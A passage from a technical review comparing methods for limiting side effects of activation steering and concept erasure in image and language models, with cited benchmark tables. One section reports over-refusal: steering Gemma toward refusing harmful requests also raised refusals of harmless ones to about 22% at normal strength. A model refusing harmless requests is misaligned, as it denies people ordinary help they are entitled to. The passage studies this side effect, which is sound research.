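Partial subtraction still worked well in Stable Diffusion v1.4. After an edit along the raw direction, a classifier recognised Snoopy in 35.0% of the pictures that should have shown him and Mickey Mouse in 94.6% of the pictures that should have shown Mickey. With partial subtraction, it recognised Snoopy in 10.8% and Mickey in 99.6%, so the edit removed Snoopy more thoroughly and affected Mickey less.

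The two methods were almost equally effective at erasing Van Gogh's style, so their side effects can be compared. The classifier recognised the style in about 33% of pictures with either method. The table shows how far three protected styles drifted, measured by FID, a distance between two sets of pictures that is 0 when they match.

| Protected style | Raw direction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|
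| Picasso | 200 | 79 |
| Rembrandt | 143 | 101 |
| Hokusai | 122 | 79 |

A second measure, the similarity between the pictures and the erased style's name, was slightly higher with partial subtraction (23.4 against 20.4), so the match is not exact. Wu and colleagues also warn that the edit may still damage concepts that are missing from the protected set or poorly represented in it.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares examples of the target with examples of other classes, and removes from the steering vector the components along which the other classes vary more than the target does. This avoids estimating a direction for each protected concept, but somebody still has to choose the other classes.

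### Separating overlapping contributions

Subtraction changes the direction of an edit. To remove a concept, we can instead work out how much each concept contributes to the activation and take away only the target's contribution.

Take the two directions from the first section, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an activation that contains one unit of the first and two of the second:

$$h = d_1 + 2\,d_2 = (2.2,\; 1.6)$$

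Projecting out $d_1$ leaves $(0, 1.6)$, which damages the second feature. Subtracting $1 \cdot d_1$ leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is $2\,d_2$. This subtraction is an oblique projection, which removes $d_1$ and keeps $d_2$ intact. PaCE (2024) combines oblique projection with sparse coding, which explains each activation with a few directions from a dictionary. According to *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), the purpose is to disentangle the concepts better than ordinary steering does.

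The result depends on what the dictionary contains. If it has only $d_1$, the best explanation of $h$ assigns 2.2 units to $d_1$, and removing them gives $(0, 1.6)$ again. A concept missing from the dictionary therefore loses as much as it would under ordinary projection. If two directions in the dictionary are nearly parallel, a little noise can shift a large contribution from one to the other.

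*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to set several concepts at once. It describes the activation with one coordinate for each concept, so that steering along a concept's direction changes only that concept's coordinate. The directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But raising the first coordinate by one still adds $d_1$ to the activation. If a later layer reads the second feature through a dot product with $d_2$, the result rises by 0.6, as it would after plain steering.

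Decomposing the steering vector instead of the activation is less reliable. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that applying an SAE directly to a steering vector can give misleading results. It cites an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing seemingly irrelevant SAE features sometimes improved steering, which suggests they were contamination.

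### Fitting a map from edits to effects

All these methods rely on geometry at one layer. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead measured how an edit changes the text. They steered Gemma-2-2B with a vector, fed the resulting text back through the model, and recorded the average activity of 16,384 SAE units. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives the vector's effects, including any contribution from later layers. For example, one unit fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its decoder vector mainly raised the activity of units for the digits of years.

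Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), repeats this measurement for 50,000 vectors. For each one, Chalnev and colleagues chose the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the change in each unit $k$ from the steering vector $x$:

$$\hat y_k = m_k\cdot x + b_k$$

The obvious next step is to solve for the vector that changes the target unit and no other. They tried this, and it worked badly. A steering vector has far fewer coordinates than the SAE has units, so it can't hold all the other units at zero, and the attempt may also magnify errors in the fitted map. The formula they adopted for target unit $j$ is simpler:

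$$s = \frac{m_j}{\lVert m_j\rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad v = \sum_k b_k\, m_k$$

The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the target. The second counteracts the changes $b_k$ that the map predicts regardless of the steering vector. The formula does not explicitly protect any particular unit. Chalnev and colleagues think some protection comes from the training data, because a vector that disturbs many units reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so it appears to have only small effects.

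They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings and London. A language model rated each text for topic and coherence, and the product of the two ratings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gave the score. At each method's best strength, the averages were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE decoder vector | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| SAE-TS | 0.36 | 0.34 |
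| Solving for the wanted change | 0.12 | not tested |

In the larger model, the difference in means scored higher than SAE-TS on four of the nine topics. Like AxBench's score, the score used here doesn't measure any concept except the target. At high strengths, the London vector made the model write almost entirely about London fashion shows and art exhibitions, which still count as London. SAE-TS also needs an SAE with a unit for the target. The SAE for the larger model had no unit for London alone, so the researchers combined three units, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

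### Choosing units by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues selected units by their output score, which doesn't require a fitted map. Common SAE evaluations are a weaker basis for a choice. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that, on several of these evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

To select units that help with a task, CorrSteer records SAE activity while the model generates answers and finds the unit in each layer whose activity correlates best with a correct answer. It then adds the decoder vectors of these units, each multiplied by the unit's average activity on correct answers. A stricter version keeps only the units that improve accuracy on separate validation questions.

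Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that change from right to wrong. On MMLU, their method and fine-tuning had almost the same effect on the target in Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer, one unit per layer | 697 | 182 | 515 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,616 | 1,108 | 508 | 0.41 |

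For the same net gain, fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers wrong. Selecting units by mutual information instead of correlation gave a ratio of 0.20, so the advantage isn't specific to correlation. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, CorrSteer's average accuracy fell from 54% to 40%, with large differences between runs.

The ratio covers only the task for which CorrSteer selected the units. Applying the units to other tasks gives a rough picture of wider side effects. Units selected for ambiguous BBQ questions raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 53.9% but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 14.0% to 11.0%.

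The side effects were larger when the target was refusing harmful requests. In one run, the researchers multiplied the edit by different strengths:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% |

At the normal strength, over-refusal rose by almost 20 points, more than the 14-point gain on the target, although Cho and colleagues describe the over-refusal as low. Half the strength gave more than half the gain, and over-refusal rose about a third as much. Selecting units by their success on one behaviour does not protect a closely related behaviour that the selection did not measure.

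### Applying the edit only to some inputs

Even a direction with many side effects does no harm on inputs that the edit never touches. Conditional steering, which Chalnev and colleagues credit to 2024 work by Lee and colleagues, first tests whether the input meets a condition. With a probe direction $g$ and a threshold $\tau$, a simple version is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha d & \text{if } g\cdot h > \tau\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

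A gate that applies a bridge edit only to travel writing would prevent the edit from changing a text about chemistry, even if the bridge direction overlapped with the direction for a chemical reagent. It would not prevent side effects on the San Francisco feature in a travel article, because the edit is supposed to run there.

Correlated concepts are also the most likely to open the gate by mistake. Wu and colleagues measured this for an existing method that edits a patch of the image only if the patch's activation aligns closely enough with the erasure direction. At the default threshold, the gate opened for 65% of the activations from protected concepts and missed 21% of those from the target. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. A gate that uses the same direction as the edit has the same overlap with correlated concepts, so a separate probe trained to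 distinguish the target from them would probably work better.

### Keeping activations within their usual range

The methods above aim at particular concepts or inputs. Another group tries to prevent the general damage that comes from unnatural activations.

The simplest precaution is to preserve the activation's length by rotating it towards the target direction instead of adding a vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, refine this. They fix the length of the edited activation $x$ and its cosine with the target direction, then choose the $x$ that minimises

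$$(x-h)\cdot\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text. Movement is therefore expensive along directions in which activations are usually large. If every direction were equally expensive, the best solution would be plain rotation.

Weighted rotation was tested on one safety-related behaviour in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy was measured on six general benchmarks. When both methods were equally successful at changing the target behaviour, weighted rotation kept up to 20 points more accuracy than adding a vector. Plain rotation did almost as well. Averaged over the strengths tested, it differed from weighted rotation by at most 2.1 points in success and 0.4 points in accuracy. Preserving the activation's length therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the weighting adds little.

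The weighting needs no list of concepts, but it doesn't isolate the target. A simpler version, which replaces the fixed length with a required rise in the target's reading, has an exact solution along $\Sigma^{-1}d$. For two concepts on separate axes, with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.6, that direction is $(1, -0.6)$. The quantity being minimized is 0.64 for this edit and 1 for the isolated edit $(1, 0)$. The minimizing edit therefore lowers the second concept whenever it raises the first, which none of the three standards requires for positively correlated concepts.

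Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, correct the activation after the edit. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a Llama model. To clean up an edited activation, they mix it with noise in equal parts and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should be a typical activation close to the edited one.

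In tests on both 500 SAE directions and vectors for three personality traits, the corrected edits expressed the target more strongly at the same fluency. Training takes up to 5.6 days on one GPU. The method also changes unedited activations, which raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstruction. It corrects each token separately, so it can't restore patterns that span several tokens.

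Luo and colleagues did not measure side effects on correlated concepts, and the correction might make them larger. If texts about the bridge nearly always mention San Francisco, an activation that strongly represents the bridge but not the city is unusual. Moving it back towards typical activations could add a representation of the city. That would bring the edit closer to meeting the observation standard and further from meeting the isolation standard.

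*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests steering along a curve, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations along a curve fitted to the days changed the model's answers smoothly and kept them close to its normal range, whereas moving them along a straight path took the answers far outside it. The method needs a curve for each concept, and the edit will also produce any change that naturally accompanies movement along that curve.

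### Comparing the methods

Few of these methods have been compared in the same test, partly because each has its own strength setting. *SwordBench* (2026) points out that a strength that suits one metric may not suit another. It avoids the problem by testing only removal with a single projection, which has no strength to tune.

| Method | Source of side effects it addresses | What it needs beforehand | What it loses | List of other concepts? |
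|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full subtraction | Overlap at the edited layer | Clean directions for protected concepts | Strength, and any meaning the concepts share | Yes |
| Partial subtraction | Small overlaps at the edited layer | The same directions | Protection where the overlap is large | Yes |
| Oblique projection (PaCE) | Confusion between overlapping contributions | A dictionary that covers the relevant concepts | Accuracy when directions are nearly parallel | Yes, as the dictionary |
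| SAE-TS | A poor match between a unit's direction and its effect on text | An SAE with a unit for the target, and thousands of steered runs | Explicit control over any other unit | No |
| CorrSteer | Units that don't improve the output | An SAE and a task with scored answers | Protection for behaviours outside the task | No |
| Conditional steering | Changes on inputs unrelated to the target | A reliable gate | The target effect on inputs the gate misses | No, but examples to train the gate |
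| Rotation, with or without weighting | General disruption from longer activations | For the weighting, a sample of ordinary activations | Control over individual concepts | No |
| Correction by diffusion | General disruption from unusual activations | A diffusion model trained on activations | Possibly the isolation of the target | No |

The methods partly complement each other, so a researcher could subtract the city component from the bridge direction, apply the edit only to suitable texts, and rotate the activation instead of lengthening it. But each extra step can undo part of another. For example, a diffusion model might restore the city component that the subtraction removed.

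A list of protected concepts gives the most specific guarantee. Several methods from earlier sections also need such a list, since balanced examples, SPLINCE and RAVEL's multi-task training all require labels for the concepts they protect. Denoising and screening units in advance don't need labels, but they don't guarantee that any particular concept will stay the same.

Protecting a listed concept from an edit can increase the side effect on an unlisted one. Suppose the bridge direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the San Francisco direction and 0.3 with the tourism direction, and those two directions are perpendicular to each other. Plain steering raises the tourism reading by 0.3 for each unit increase in the bridge reading. If we subtract the San Francisco component from the steering vector and scale up the remainder until the bridge reading again rises by one unit, the tourism reading rises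 by about 1.6.
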